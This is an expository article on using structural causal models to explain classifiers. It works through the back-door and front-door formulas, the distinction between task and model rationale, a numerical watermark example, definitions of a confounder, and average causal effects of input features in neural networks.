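# Structural causal models for explaining classifiers: which input patterns a model relies on and which only accompany them

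## Classifiers, explanations and structural causal models

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a product review, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers for images and text are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers or more, and it is hard to tell from those numbers why a network classified a given photograph as "horse". Researchers in explainable AI look for the reason in other ways. They often face the difficulty that an input usually contains several patterns that go together with the correct class, while the prediction may depend on only some of them. For example, a classifier may rely on the animal's shape or on a watermark that one website prints on its horse pictures. Researchers can define the difference between patterns that affect the prediction and patterns that only accompany the class exactly by using structural causal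 models, a formalism that the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others developed to distinguish causes from correlations.

### What a classifier computes

A classifier is a function f that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d), such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns one score per class. The class with the highest score is the prediction, and a final step often turns the scores into probabilities.

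Training sets the adjustable numbers, written θ. Liu, Chaudhary and Wang (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning*, write the standard recipe as choosing the θ that minimizes

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x; θ), y)

over n examples with known labels y, where the loss ℓ measures how far a prediction is from its label. Nothing in this expression refers to how the inputs and labels came about, so any pattern that helps to predict the label also helps to lower the loss. Their example is a classifier for sea turtles and tortoises. Most photographs of sea turtles have blue water in the background, while tortoises turn up in all sorts of places. A network trained on such pictures will probably pick up the water, where a marine biologist would look at the feet or the shell. Its accuracy can look fine until someone deploys it where backgrounds and animals no longer go together.

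### Attributions, rationales and counterfactual explanations

A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its contribution to one prediction. A contribution must be measured relative to something, so many methods divide up the difference f(x) − f(x′) between the model's score for the actual input x and its score for a reference input x′, such as an all-black image. Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint result, are a common way to do this. For images, people usually display the attribution scores as a heatmap, also called a saliency map. An early method, from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), computes the derivative of the class score with respect to every pixel of the image and shades each pixel by the size of its derivative. A large value means that a tiny change to that pixel would change the class score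 a lot.

Different attribution methods often produce different heatmaps. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same ordering of features. They conclude that every attribution rests on assumptions, and that a heatmap is not interpretable unless those assumptions are stated.

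A selected rationale is a short part of the input that suffices for the prediction. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built a system for text from two networks. The generator selects words from a review, and the encoder predicts the rating from those words alone. Training minimizes the prediction error plus penalties for each selected word and each break between selected stretches, which pushes the generator toward a few coherent phrases. On beer reviews, the system might support a five-star rating for looks with the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". About 96% of the words it selected for appearance were in sentences that human annotators had marked as about appearance, compared with 81% for a baseline that used attention weights. Such a rationale is sufficient for the prediction, but another phrase in the same review might have sufficed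 too.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have produced a different output. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. Their definition holds all other variables constant and prefers the smallest change that alters the output, though they add that several different changes may help the applicant more than the single smallest one. Such an explanation describes the model and need not be true of the world. If a man trusts a woman because she is a Capricorn, then "if she were not a Capricorn, he would not trust her" correctly describes his belief, whether or not astrology is true.

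### Why explanation calls for causal language

People who use these tools to ask why a model gave an answer usually want to know what would have changed it. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, interprets why-questions about single decisions as a search for the smallest changes to the input that would alter the output. The philosopher James Woodward holds the more general view that a causal explanation always explains why an outcome occurred rather than some alternative. *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little* (2021) adopts Woodward's view and argues that an explanation needs both a list of altered inputs and a general relation between inputs and prediction that supports those alterations, much as a physicist wants the governing equation and not just a few instances of it.

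Not every philosopher agrees that explanation has this contrastive form. According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), David-Hillel Ruben thinks that traditional theories of explanation can manage without the contrast. For classifiers, there is a more practical reason to think causally. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* that a model can encode many features without using all of them. A hiring model might hold information about an applicant's gender that has no influence on its output. Finding the information inside the network therefore does not show whether the output depends on it. A faithful explanation has to match what the prediction depends on. According to Sarpong and Commey, most attribution methods do not measure this dependence directly but compute associations relative to a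 chosen reference, which become causal effects only under assumptions that authors rarely state.

### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model (SCM) describes how the values in a system come about. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four ingredients:

- the variables V₁, …, V_n that the model is meant to account for;
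- background variables U, or noise, which stand for everything the model leaves unexplained;
- one structural equation per variable, V_i ← f_i(PA_i, U_i), which computes V_i from its direct causes PA_i (its "parents") and its noise;
- a probability distribution over the noise.

The arrow in the equation means that the right side determines the left side, not the reverse. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its child turns the equations into a graph, which normally has no cycles. The descendants of X are the variables reachable from X by following arrows forward. Much of the graph's content is in its missing arrows, since each one means that one variable has no direct effect on another. In *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, Pearl (1995) also assumes that the noise terms are independent of one another. An omitted factor that influences two variables must therefore be added to the graph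 as its own variable, even if nobody can measure it.

A rule for interventions makes the model causal rather than just an elaborate regression. To apply do(X = x), we replace the equation for X with the constant x, keep the other equations and the noise unchanged, and solve again. X no longer depends on its usual causes, but its descendants still depend on X. Conditioning on X = x instead keeps all the equations and selects the cases in which X happened to equal x.

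A dice game from Bareinboim and colleagues shows how much conditioning on a variable can differ from intervening on it. A player rolls two dice. X is their sum, and Y is the first minus the second. If the sum is 2, both dice show 1 and the difference is zero, so P(Y = 0 | X = 2) = 1. Now suppose that the scorekeeper writes down 2 whatever the dice show. This intervention, do(X = 2), has no effect on the dice, so P(Y = 0 | do(X = 2)) stays at 1/6, even though the sum is strong evidence about the difference.

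The rule assumes that an intervention on one variable leaves the other equations unchanged. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, call this autonomy and warn that real systems can violate it. For example, giving patients a treatment may change how they behave or report their symptoms, in which case the old equation for the outcome no longer holds.

### Association, intervention, counterfactual

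Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts causal questions into three levels. The example of taking an aspirin for a headache illustrates the differences between them.

| Level | Question | Notation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Association | Do people who take aspirin lose their headaches more often? | P(y \| x) |
| Intervention | If I take an aspirin now, will my headache go? | P(y \| do(x)) |
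| Counterfactual | I took one and the headache went. Would it have gone anyway? | P(y_x \| x′, y′) |

The last expression is the probability that Y would have been y had X been x, given that X was actually x′ and Y was y′.

The three answers can conflict, as in Bareinboim and colleagues' small model of a drug. A quarter of the population is naturally resistant to a disease. A visible symptom appears in 95% of the resistant people and in nobody else. Doctors give the drug to 90% of those with the symptom and 10% of those without. Resistant people who take it survive, and everyone else who takes it dies. Without the drug, 70% of the resistant people and 30% of the others survive.

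Giving the drug to everyone would leave 25% of people alive, while giving it to nobody would leave 40%. In the records, however, 74% of the people who took it survived, against 32% of those who did not, because the drug goes mostly to people who are resistant anyway. At the third level, one can ask what share of the people who died untreated would have lived with the drug. No experiment could measure this directly, because those people are dead, but it can be calculated in three steps: use what happened to update the probabilities of the noise, replace the equation for the drug, and solve for survival. Only about 2% of these people were resistant, so the answer is about 2%.

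One can answer questions at a lower level with information from a higher one, but Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost all SCMs, data from one level do not determine the answers to questions at the levels above. Inferring the effects of interventions from observational data requires assumptions about the graph.

### Chains, common causes and common effects

Three small graphs are the building blocks for everything that follows, and conditioning on the middle variable has a different consequence in each.

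In a chain X → M → Y, M is a mediator, which passes the effect of X on to Y. For example, smoking leaves tar in the lungs, and the tar promotes cancer. X and Y are correlated, but if X has no other route to Y, the correlation disappears among cases with the same value of M.

In the structure X ← Z → Y, Z is a confounder because it causes both X and Y. Wang and colleagues use the example of a job-training program. Motivated people are more likely to enroll, and also more likely to find work whether or not they enroll. Enrollment and employment would therefore be correlated even if the program had no effect. Comparing people with equal motivation removes the part of the correlation that is due to motivation.

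In a common effect, X → C ← Y, the variable C is a collider. X and Y start out independent, and conditioning on C makes them dependent. For example, the two dice are independent, but once you learn that their sum is 7, you can work out either die from the other. Partial information about the sum, such as that it was high, also creates some dependence, which is why the rules below treat descendants of a collider like the collider itself.

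In both a chain and a common cause, X and Y are correlated but become independent given the middle variable. Distinguishing the two graphs therefore requires a further assumption or an intervention, however much observational data we have on these three variables.

In larger graphs, d-separation combines these cases into one rule. A path between X and Y can follow arrows in either direction. A set S of conditioning variables blocks the path if the path runs through the middle of a chain or a common cause that belongs to S. S also blocks the path if it runs through a collider and neither the collider nor any of its descendants belongs to S. When S blocks every path between X and Y, it d-separates them, and the SCM implies that X and Y are independent given S. The converse usually holds, but it can fail when two effects cancel exactly.

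### The back-door and front-door formulas

These rules tell an analyst when observational data suffice to work out the effect of an intervention. The trouble comes from back-door paths, the paths between X and Y that start with an arrow into X. They carry correlation that is not due to any effect of X. Pearl shows that a set of observed variables Z is enough to remove it if no member of Z is a descendant of X and Z blocks every back-door path from X to Y. Then

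P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

The formula takes the probability of y among cases with X = x separately for each value of z, then averages these probabilities, weighting each z by its share of the whole population. This requires cases with X = x at every value of z. Plain conditioning weights each z by its share among the cases with X = x, which gives a very different result in the drug example. The symptom satisfies the back-door condition because resistance influences the doctors' choice only through the symptom. Everyone who has the symptom and takes the drug survives, but only 1.6% of those who take it without the symptom do. About 24% of the population has the symptom, so the formula gives 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.016 ≈ 0.25, the true effect of treating everyone. Among those who took the drug, 74% have the symptom, so weighting by their shares produces the misleadingly high survival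 rate in the records.

The adjustment set excludes descendants of X because adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect one wants to measure. Wang and colleagues show that adjusting for a by-product of a mediator can also bias the answer, by opening a path through a collider.

Sometimes the confounder is out of reach. Suppose that an unobserved gene makes people crave nicotine and also gives them cancer. Nobody can adjust for it, but the front-door formula offers a way around through a mediator M, here the tar in the lungs:

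P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, m) P(x′).

The formula combines the effect of smoking on tar, P(m | x), with the effect of tar on cancer, the inner sum. The first can be read directly from the data because nothing confounds smoking and tar. The second is computed by back-door adjustment for smoking (x′). Pearl requires that M intercept every directed path from X to Y, that there be no back-door path from X to M, and that X block every back-door path from M to Y. These conditions are demanding, and the formula gives a wrong answer if smoking also causes cancer by a route that bypasses tar, or if the gene affects how much tar builds up.

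## Causes of the label and causes of the prediction

A labelled photograph has a correct label, Y, and a classifier gives it a prediction, Ŷ. The label and the prediction have different causes, but these are easy to confuse because a good classifier's predictions nearly always match the labels. For example, printing a watermark on a photo of a cat may change the prediction to "dog" without changing the correct label.

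### One graph for the label and one for the prediction

Consider a classifier that separates photos of dogs from photos of cats. The first graph describes how the photos and their labels come about:

W ← E → S → Y

In this example, the environment E is the website a photo comes from. Websites differ in how often they show dogs and how often they watermark their pictures, so E influences both the shape of the animal, S, and the watermark, W. The shape is a discriminative factor, meaning a property that determines the correct label, Y. We assume for now that an annotator assigns Y by looking at the animal. No arrow leaves W, so the watermark has no effect on the label. W and Y are correlated only because the path W ← E → S → Y connects them.

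The second graph describes what happens when someone runs the trained model:

S → X ← W, and X → Ŷ

The shape, the watermark and everything else in the picture make up the pixels X. The equation for the last arrow is the classifier, Ŷ = f(X). It has no noise term, and anyone with access to the model can evaluate it on any input. The label does not appear in this graph. Labels influenced f during training, but correcting a wrong label in the dataset afterwards changes no prediction.

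Training connects the two graphs. Because W helps to predict Y, f can come to depend on W even though Y does not. E also still influences both S and W while the model is running, which affects what can be learned about f just by watching its outputs.

Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*. They write that a model's input always causes its prediction, but that it rarely makes sense to treat the input as a cause of the true attribute. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) applies this distinction to clinical trials in which some physicians get a model's help and others do not. Its causal graph has one node for the patient's true diagnosis, which the hospital may not record until discharge, and another for the predicted diagnosis, which is a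 deterministic function of the patient's features.

### Task rationale and model rationale

Each graph has its own definition of the part of the input that matters. The task rationale is the part that determines the correct label. In the first graph, this is the part of the photo that shows the animal's shape, and once S is known, W carries no further information about Y. The model rationale is the part that, if changed, would change the model's prediction.

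The arrows of the second graph are not enough to identify the model rationale. The path W → X → Ŷ exists for every classifier, even one that ignores watermarks, because a watermark always changes the pixels. Whether it also changes the prediction depends on the function f. *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers* (O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a classifier that detects the color of an object. Changing the object's shape or color changes the image, but only the color affects the output.

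The model rationale and the task rationale can overlap fully, partly or not at all. They do not overlap when a model recognizes dogs by watermarks on the images. The model rationale can even include a pattern that is uncorrelated with the label. One example is a suppressor, a feature that helps the model subtract noise from a more useful feature.

Some published methods are designed to find the task rationale, although they are often described as explaining models. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?*, call the select-then-predict approach of Lei and colleagues "data-centric" because it is meant to explain the connection between a text and its label rather than the output of a specific model. Such systems are usually scored by their overlap with the words that human annotators marked, which suits that aim. Overlap is a poor score for an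 explanation of an existing model, because if the model relies on the wrong words, a faithful explanation should have low overlap.

### A watermark in numbers

An example with two photo sources shows how far correlation with a prediction can be from an effect on it. The sources supply equally many photos:

| | Source A | Source B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photos that show dogs | 90% | 10% |
| Photos with a watermark | 87.5% | 12.5% |

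The remaining photos show cats. Within each source, animal and watermark are independent, so a dog from source A is no more likely to have a watermark than a cat from the same source. Pooling the sources still creates a correlation. Watermarked dogs make up 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.125 = 40% of all photos, and dogs without a watermark make up 10%. Watermarked cats make up 10%, and cats without a watermark make up 40%. So 80% of dogs and 20% of cats have the watermark.

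Let S = 1 for a dog and W = 1 for a watermark, and consider three classifiers whose output is a score for "dog":

- f₁ = S, which uses only the shape;
- f₂ = W, which uses only the watermark;
- f₃ = 0.5S + 0.5W, which uses both equally.

An observer who cannot look inside the models might compare their average outputs on photos with and without the watermark. Dogs appear in 80% of the watermarked photos and 20% of the others, so even f₁ gives watermarked photos a much higher average score. To find the effect of do(W), one would instead add or remove the watermark in each photo without changing the animal.

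| Classifier | Mean output with watermark | Mean output without | Difference | Effect of do(W) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| f₁ (shape) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| f₂ (watermark) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| f₃ (both) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

For any classifier aS + bW, the difference is b + 0.6a. The first term is the effect of the watermark, and the second comes from the dogs that tend to appear with it. The observed differences for f₁ and f₃ are fairly close, though one classifier ignores watermarks and the other gives them half the weight.

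The back-door formula recovers the effects without editing photos. Adjusting for the shape S is enough because it blocks the only back-door path from the watermark to the prediction, W ← E → S → X → Ŷ. For f₃, dogs score 1 with the watermark and 0.5 without it, while cats score 0.5 and 0. The difference is 0.5 in both groups, so the weighted average is also 0.5. For f₁ both differences are 0, and for f₂ both are 1. Adjusting for the source works equally well. In source A, dogs make up 90% of photos both with and without the watermark, so the average output of f₃ is 0.95 with it and 0.45 without.

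The same calculation with the label in place of the prediction gives a raw difference of 0.6 and an effect of 0. The watermark is therefore spurious for the label, meaning that it is correlated with Y but does not affect it, even though it is a cause of the predictions of f₂ and f₃. When people say that a model relies on "a mere correlation", they are describing how the pattern relates to the label, but the pattern still causally affects the model's prediction.

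The correct attribution scores also depend on whether the target is the label or the prediction. In *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025) compute Shapley values from the effects of interventions on either the original outcome Y or a model's noiseless output, which then replaces Y. They prove that a variable with no directed path to the target gets a score of zero, so the watermark in a photo of a dog scores 0 when the target is the label. The watermark scores 0.5 when the target is f₂, which is the whole difference between the output of 1 for this photo and the average output of 0.5. For f₃, it scores 0.25.

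Now suppose the two websites swap watermarking practices and nothing else changes. The watermark then appears on 20% of dogs and 80% of cats. The three differences in the table become −0.6, 1 and 0.2, while the effects of do(W) stay at 0, 1 and 0.5. The accuracy of f₂ falls from 80% to 20% because it depends on the watermark as strongly as before, but the correlation between the watermark and the label has reversed.

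Adjustment would fail if every dog had a watermark and no cat did. S and W would then be equal in every photo, and all three classifiers would give identical outputs on the whole dataset, however large it was. To distinguish them, someone would have to produce a photo in which S and W differ, for instance by erasing the watermark from a dog photo, and run the model on it.

### The source, the watermark and the word "confounder"

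Many papers call the watermark itself a confounder. One is *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), whose experiment on attribution maps uses the same 80% and 20% rates. It uses the term this way when describing an earlier classifier that relied on a photographer's watermark to recognize horses. The next paragraph of the paper defines confounding more strictly, as occurring when an unobserved variable influences both an input feature and the label. By that definition, the confounder is the photo source, and the watermark is a confounded pattern.

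In statistics, a variable is a confounder only relative to a particular cause (the "exposure") and a particular outcome. *On the definition of a confounder* (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2013) checks six candidate definitions for two properties. Adjusting for all confounders should remove all confounding, and adjusting for any one of them should help to remove or reduce bias in at least some context. The traditional definition, roughly a variable associated with both exposure and outcome, lacks the second property, since adjusting for such a variable can introduce bias where there was none. The only candidate with both properties defines a confounder as a member of some minimally sufficient adjustment set, which is a set of variables that is enough to remove the confounding but would not be if any were dropped.

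This definition covers only variables other than the exposure, so the watermark cannot confound its own effect. The source and the animal's shape are both confounders of the watermark's effect on f₃, because adjusting for either one is enough. The watermark's effect on f₂ has no confounder, because the output of f₂ equals W whatever the animal looks like, so the raw difference of 1 is the effect.

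If the exposure is instead the shape, the watermark does qualify as a confounder for f₃, since adjusting for it blocks the path S ← E → W → X → Ŷ. This may be why people call it a confounder, since it interferes with measuring how much the model relies on the animal's shape. Even then, the source is the common cause, and the watermark only transmits its influence. Reserving "confounder" for the common cause is useful in practice because the two have different remedies. One can erase a watermark from a photo, but dealing with the source requires collecting data differently or adjusting for it.

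Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, use "confounder" in yet another sense. They study datasets in which people have annotated each image with concepts, such as the color of a bird's wing. Their confounder influences both the image and the concept annotations but is independent of the label. An example would be an irrelevant background that affects the annotators' judgment. In a dataset of bird photos, they could predict 112 of 312 concepts more accurately from the image than from the species label, and they take this as evidence of noise or of such hidden influences. This kind of confounder distorts the relation between images and concepts, but it creates no correlation between the background and the label, so it would not by itself lead a classifier to rely on the background.

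### How published graphs differ

Researchers often use the same letters for different things in causal graphs for classifiers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) draw the causal graph of the label in *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*, which introduces a training method for selecting the causal part of an input. Their inputs are networks of nodes and edges, such as molecules. In their artificial dataset, each input consists of a small motif (a cycle, a "house" or a "crane") attached to a larger base (a tree, a ladder or a wheel), and the motif alone determines the label. They call the causal part C and the non-causal rest S, so their S corresponds to the watermark above. If most houses in the training data are attached to trees, a model can get high accuracy by recognizing trees.

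Wu and colleagues allow three relations between the causal part of the input, C, and the non-causal part, S. C and S may be independent, C may cause S, or an environment may cause both. If C causes S, then C is the confounder, because it influences both S and the label. Wu and colleagues say this explicitly, but they use the term more loosely in their list of notation, where they call S the "confounding subgraph".

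When C causes S, the effect of C on a prediction can mean two things. In one example, a motif has a 60% chance of getting its matching base and a 20% chance of getting each of the other two. If a classifier looks only at the base, setting the motif to "house" before the base is drawn raises the probability of the prediction "house" from 20% to 60%. Swapping the motif in a finished input has no effect. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) calls the first quantity the total effect of an intervention on a model's output and the second the natural direct effect, for which all other variables keep the values they had. The model rationale concerns the direct effect, since it is about what the model does with a given input.

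O'Shaughnessy and colleagues draw the other graph, the one for the prediction. They propose three principles for choosing it:

1. The graph should describe the causal structure of the data and not just its correlations.
2. The explanation should come from the classifier's output rather than from the true classes.
3. The graph should contain a causal link, possibly indirect, from the input X to the output.

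In their own graph, two groups of hidden factors, α and β, jointly generate the input X, and X determines the classifier's output. A learning procedure looks for factors where changing α changes the output a lot and β accounts for the remaining variation in the data.

They also require all the factors to be independent. The influence of α is then easy to measure because it equals the mutual information between α and the output, a standard measure of statistical dependence. But shape and watermark are correlated in the two-source example, so they could not be separate factors in such a model, and mutual information would not measure their influence. The mutual information between the watermark and the output of f₁ is about 0.28 bits, even though the watermark has zero effect on f₁. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues warn that mutual information is correlational in general and that its causal meaning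 in their method depends on their modeling choices.

The graph of Liu, Deng and colleagues is closest to the first graph above. In their main example, annotators judge a beer's appearance from the comments on appearance in a review. A good brand tends to make beer that both looks and tastes good, so comments on taste also predict the appearance label. The brand corresponds to the photo source, and the comments on taste to the watermark.

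| Work | Variables behind the input | Relation between them | Final outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wu and colleagues | C determines the label, S does not | independent, C → S, or a common cause E | true label, written Y |
| Liu, Deng and colleagues | C determines the label, S is correlated with it, N is noise | unobserved common cause U of C and S | true label, written Y |
| O'Shaughnessy and colleagues | α changes the output, β does not | independent | classifier output, also written Y |
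| Bjøru and colleagues | meaningful concepts z, remaining factors w | concepts may cause one another; z and w are independent | prediction, written ŷ |

### Which graph a question needs

Karimi sorts the questions people ask of explainable AI into three groups. Questions about data concern what explains the distribution of the inputs and which underlying factors generate them. Questions about the model concern how it turns inputs into outputs and how its internal mechanisms work. Questions about single decisions concern why the model made a particular decision and why it would have decided differently had the input been different.

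In the two-source example, "Why do most dog photos have a watermark?" is a question about the data. The first graph shows the reason, which is that most dog photos come from a website that watermarks its pictures. "How much does the model rely on watermarks?" is about the model, and for f₃ the answer is 0.5. "Would this photo have got the same score without its watermark?" is about a decision. For a watermarked dog, the answer is no, because f₃ would have given 0.5 instead of 1.

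The groups are not always easy to separate. Karimi gives "Why are most successful applicants male?" as an example of a question about the world. If a model chose which applicants succeeded, a full answer needs both graphs, because it depends on who applied and on how the model processed the applications.

Advice to people who want a different decision also needs both. Work on algorithmic recourse, the study of such advice, distinguishes gaming, which changes the prediction but not the underlying outcome, from improvement, which changes both (*A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, 2021). Adding a watermark to a cat photo games f₂. A loan applicant would game the model with a change that got the loan approved without making them any more likely to repay it. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) therefore recommend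 only actions that also improve the applicant's real situation.

An audit, by contrast, should reveal changes that game the model, so the 2021 paper treats auditing a model and advising the people it judges as separate goals of explanation. According to *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), when people follow advice that only games a model, over time the model becomes less accurate, its developers have to redesign it, and the old advice often stops working.

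*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) makes a similar-sounding but different distinction, between two ways of computing Shapley values, one of which lets correlations between features affect the scores. Both explain a model's output rather than the true label.

### When the label causes the features

So far an annotator has assigned the label by looking at the photo, so the arrow runs from S to Y. In many tasks it runs from Y to S. For example, a disease causes the shadow on an X-ray, and painting a shadow onto the image would not make the patient ill. Bahadori and Heckerman assume throughout that the label causes the discriminative concepts, which cause the features. The dog photos also fit this direction if Y is the animal's actual species rather than the label an annotator gave it.

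The prediction graph stays the same, because the model still computes Ŷ from X, and so the model rationale stays the same too. The task rationale becomes harder to define. The environment now influences the species directly, and the species influences the visible shape:

W ← E → Y → S

In this graph, the watermark still carries information about the species once the shape is known, unless the shape reveals the species with certainty. Suppose that, because of blur and odd angles, only 90% of dogs look like dogs in their photos and 10% of cats do too, with or without a watermark. With the two sources as before, an animal that looks like a dog is a dog in 97% of photos with a watermark but in only 69% of photos without one. On this data, the best possible classifier would use the watermark. The shape would fail the condition that Wu and colleagues use to define the causal part, which is that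 the rest of the input carries no further information about the label.

The task rationale can't be defined as whatever the label causes either, because people can make a label cause almost anything. Clark and colleagues added watermarks to the photos at rates that depended on whether the photo showed a dog or a cat, so in their data the species caused the watermark. The relation between species and shape comes from biology and should hold on other websites, while the researchers chose the relation between species and watermark and could have chosen a different one. To pick out the task rationale here, one needs to know which relations would survive a change of environment, which the direction of the arrows does not show.

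The direction of causation between a feature and the outcome may also vary between environments. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) gives an artificial example with two features. The first causes the outcome in both environments. The second carries information about the outcome in both, but it is an effect of the outcome in one and a cause of it in the other.

### Redundant and inseparable patterns

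Both definitions have a problem when either of two patterns is enough on its own. Suppose a photo shows a dog's head and body, and a model answers "dog" if it detects either. Covering only the head or only the body leaves the prediction unchanged, so neither seems to matter when we test one part at a time. Covering both changes the answer, so the test for a model rationale has to include changes to sets of patterns.

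A pattern is necessary for a prediction if removing it would change the prediction, and sufficient if adding it to an input that lacks it would produce the prediction. For the model above, head and body are each sufficient, but neither is necessary when both are present. If a model requires both, each is necessary but neither is sufficient alone. Bjøru and colleagues build their explanations on the probability of sufficiency, which is the probability that setting a concept to a new value would change the prediction for a given input. In one of their examples, a classifier labeled two people in photos as young. Adding glasses was not sufficient to change the label for either person, but giving the man gray hair was sufficient to change his.

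They add that changing a feature can be enough to change a model's answer without showing that the feature's original value was necessary for the original answer. For example, a model might answer "dog" for brown or black fur and "cat" for orange fur. Turning a brown animal orange changes the answer, but brown was not necessary for "dog", because black fur gives the same answer.

Redundancy also means that a task can have several rationales. If the head and the body each determine the label on their own, either one fits the definition. Wu and colleagues prefer the smallest part that suffices. Finding it can take time exponential in the size of the input, so in their experiments they fix the size of the selected part in advance. Preferring small parts is reasonable for the task rationale, where any sufficient part will do, but not for the model rationale, because a model may well use both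 patterns, or only the larger one.

In other cases the patterns cannot be separated by location. Wu and colleagues describe an input made up of several house motifs. The type of motif determines the label, while the way the houses are joined, in a line or in a ring, is only correlated with the label. Cutting the ring apart to remove the misleading arrangement could also destroy some of the houses. Motif type and arrangement are still distinct variables in a causal graph, and one can ask how each affects the prediction, but the input cannot be divided into a causal part and a non-causal part that correspond to them.

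## The effect of a single input feature

To measure how one input feature affects a prediction, we have to decide what the other features do when it changes. Suppose a model predicts a day's bike rentals from the season and the temperature, and we change the season from summer to winter. We could hold the temperature at 30°C, even though that is unrealistic for winter. We could draw temperatures at random from the whole year and average the predictions. Or we could let the temperature drop, as it normally would in winter. If the model uses only the temperature, the first two methods give an effect of zero, while the third gives a large one.

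### A neural network as a structural causal model

*Neural Network Attributions* (Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues, 2019) treats a trained network as an SCM. Each neuron is a variable whose structural equation computes its value from the neurons in the previous layer. Substituting the hidden layers' equations into one another leaves a small graph with an arrow from each input to the output. The inputs may be correlated because of common causes outside the network, but no input causes another.

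They define the average causal effect of setting input xᵢ to the value α as

ACE(xᵢ = α) = E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − baselineᵢ.

The baseline is the average of E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] over all values α between the feature's minimum and maximum, with every value equally likely. This avoids a problem with fixed references such as an all-zero input, which can give different attributions when all the inputs are shifted by a constant. In the two-source example, the classifier f₃ gives shape and watermark half the weight each. Its average output is 0.75 when every photo has the watermark and 0.25 when none does. The baseline is 0.5, so the average causal effect of having a watermark is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. For f₁, which uses only the shape, the effect is 0.

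The obvious way to estimate E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] is to set xᵢ to α in every training example, run the network and average the outputs. That takes a pass through the whole dataset for each value of each feature. Chattopadhyay and colleagues use a second-order Taylor approximation instead:

E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Tr(H C).

Here μ is the vector of average inputs with α in position i, H is the matrix of second derivatives of f at μ, and C is the covariance matrix of the inputs with row and column i set to zero. The first-order terms drop out because deviations from the mean average to zero. Setting xᵢ does not affect the means and covariances of the other inputs, so these can be computed directly from the data. A polynomial fitted to the results for several values of α then quickly estimates the results for other values. On a network for handwritten digits, avoiding the full computation of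 H also reduced the time per calculation from 3.04 to 0.04 seconds.

The approximation requires a smooth f and is exact when f is at most quadratic. In a network made only of piecewise-linear units, the second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so the correction term vanishes and the estimate is just the output at the average input.

One of their tests shows why an explanation should target the prediction, not the label. They trained a recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time, on sequences whose class depended on the first three values. The network reached 98.94% accuracy, yet their method gave the third value a score of zero. When they replaced each of the three values with noise in a million test sequences, the prediction changed 1,956 times for the first value, 9 times for the second and never for the third, so the network had not learned to use the third value.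 Integrated gradients, a method that adds up derivatives along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one, gave that value a positive score. The noise test supports the zero score better than it supports the rest of their method's ranking, because the average causal effect was larger for the second value than for the first.

Averaging over the other inputs can also hide how a feature's effect depends on them. In the function y = ab, raising a by one adds b to the output, so a matters more when b is 100 than when b is 5. Integrated gradients reflects this difference. With the reference a = b = 2, it gives a = 3 a score of 3.5 if b = 5 and 51 if b = 100. Chattopadhyay and colleagues use this example to criticize the method, and regard the difference as a bias because a has the same value in both cases. The average causal effect hides the difference, and it can even hide a dependence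 completely. Suppose a model returns 1 when exactly one of two independent coin flips is heads (the XOR function). Setting either flip to heads leaves the average output at ½, so both average causal effects are zero, although the output depends on both flips.

### Indirect effects between inputs

In an ordinary network, an input can affect the output only directly. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to inputs that affect one another. Its example is a model that predicts income from socioeconomic status, education and job role. In the world, status influences education and job role, and education influences job role. For fairness, one might accept an effect of status on predicted income that passes through education but reject one that does not.

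Both effects are relative to a reference value x* of the feature X. Let Z be the features that X directly causes. The direct effect, as before, is the change in the model's output when X changes from x* to x and nothing else changes. The indirect effect is the change in output when X stays at x* and Z takes the values it would have if X were x. The two effects add up to the total effect if X and Z do not interact in the model, but in general they need not.

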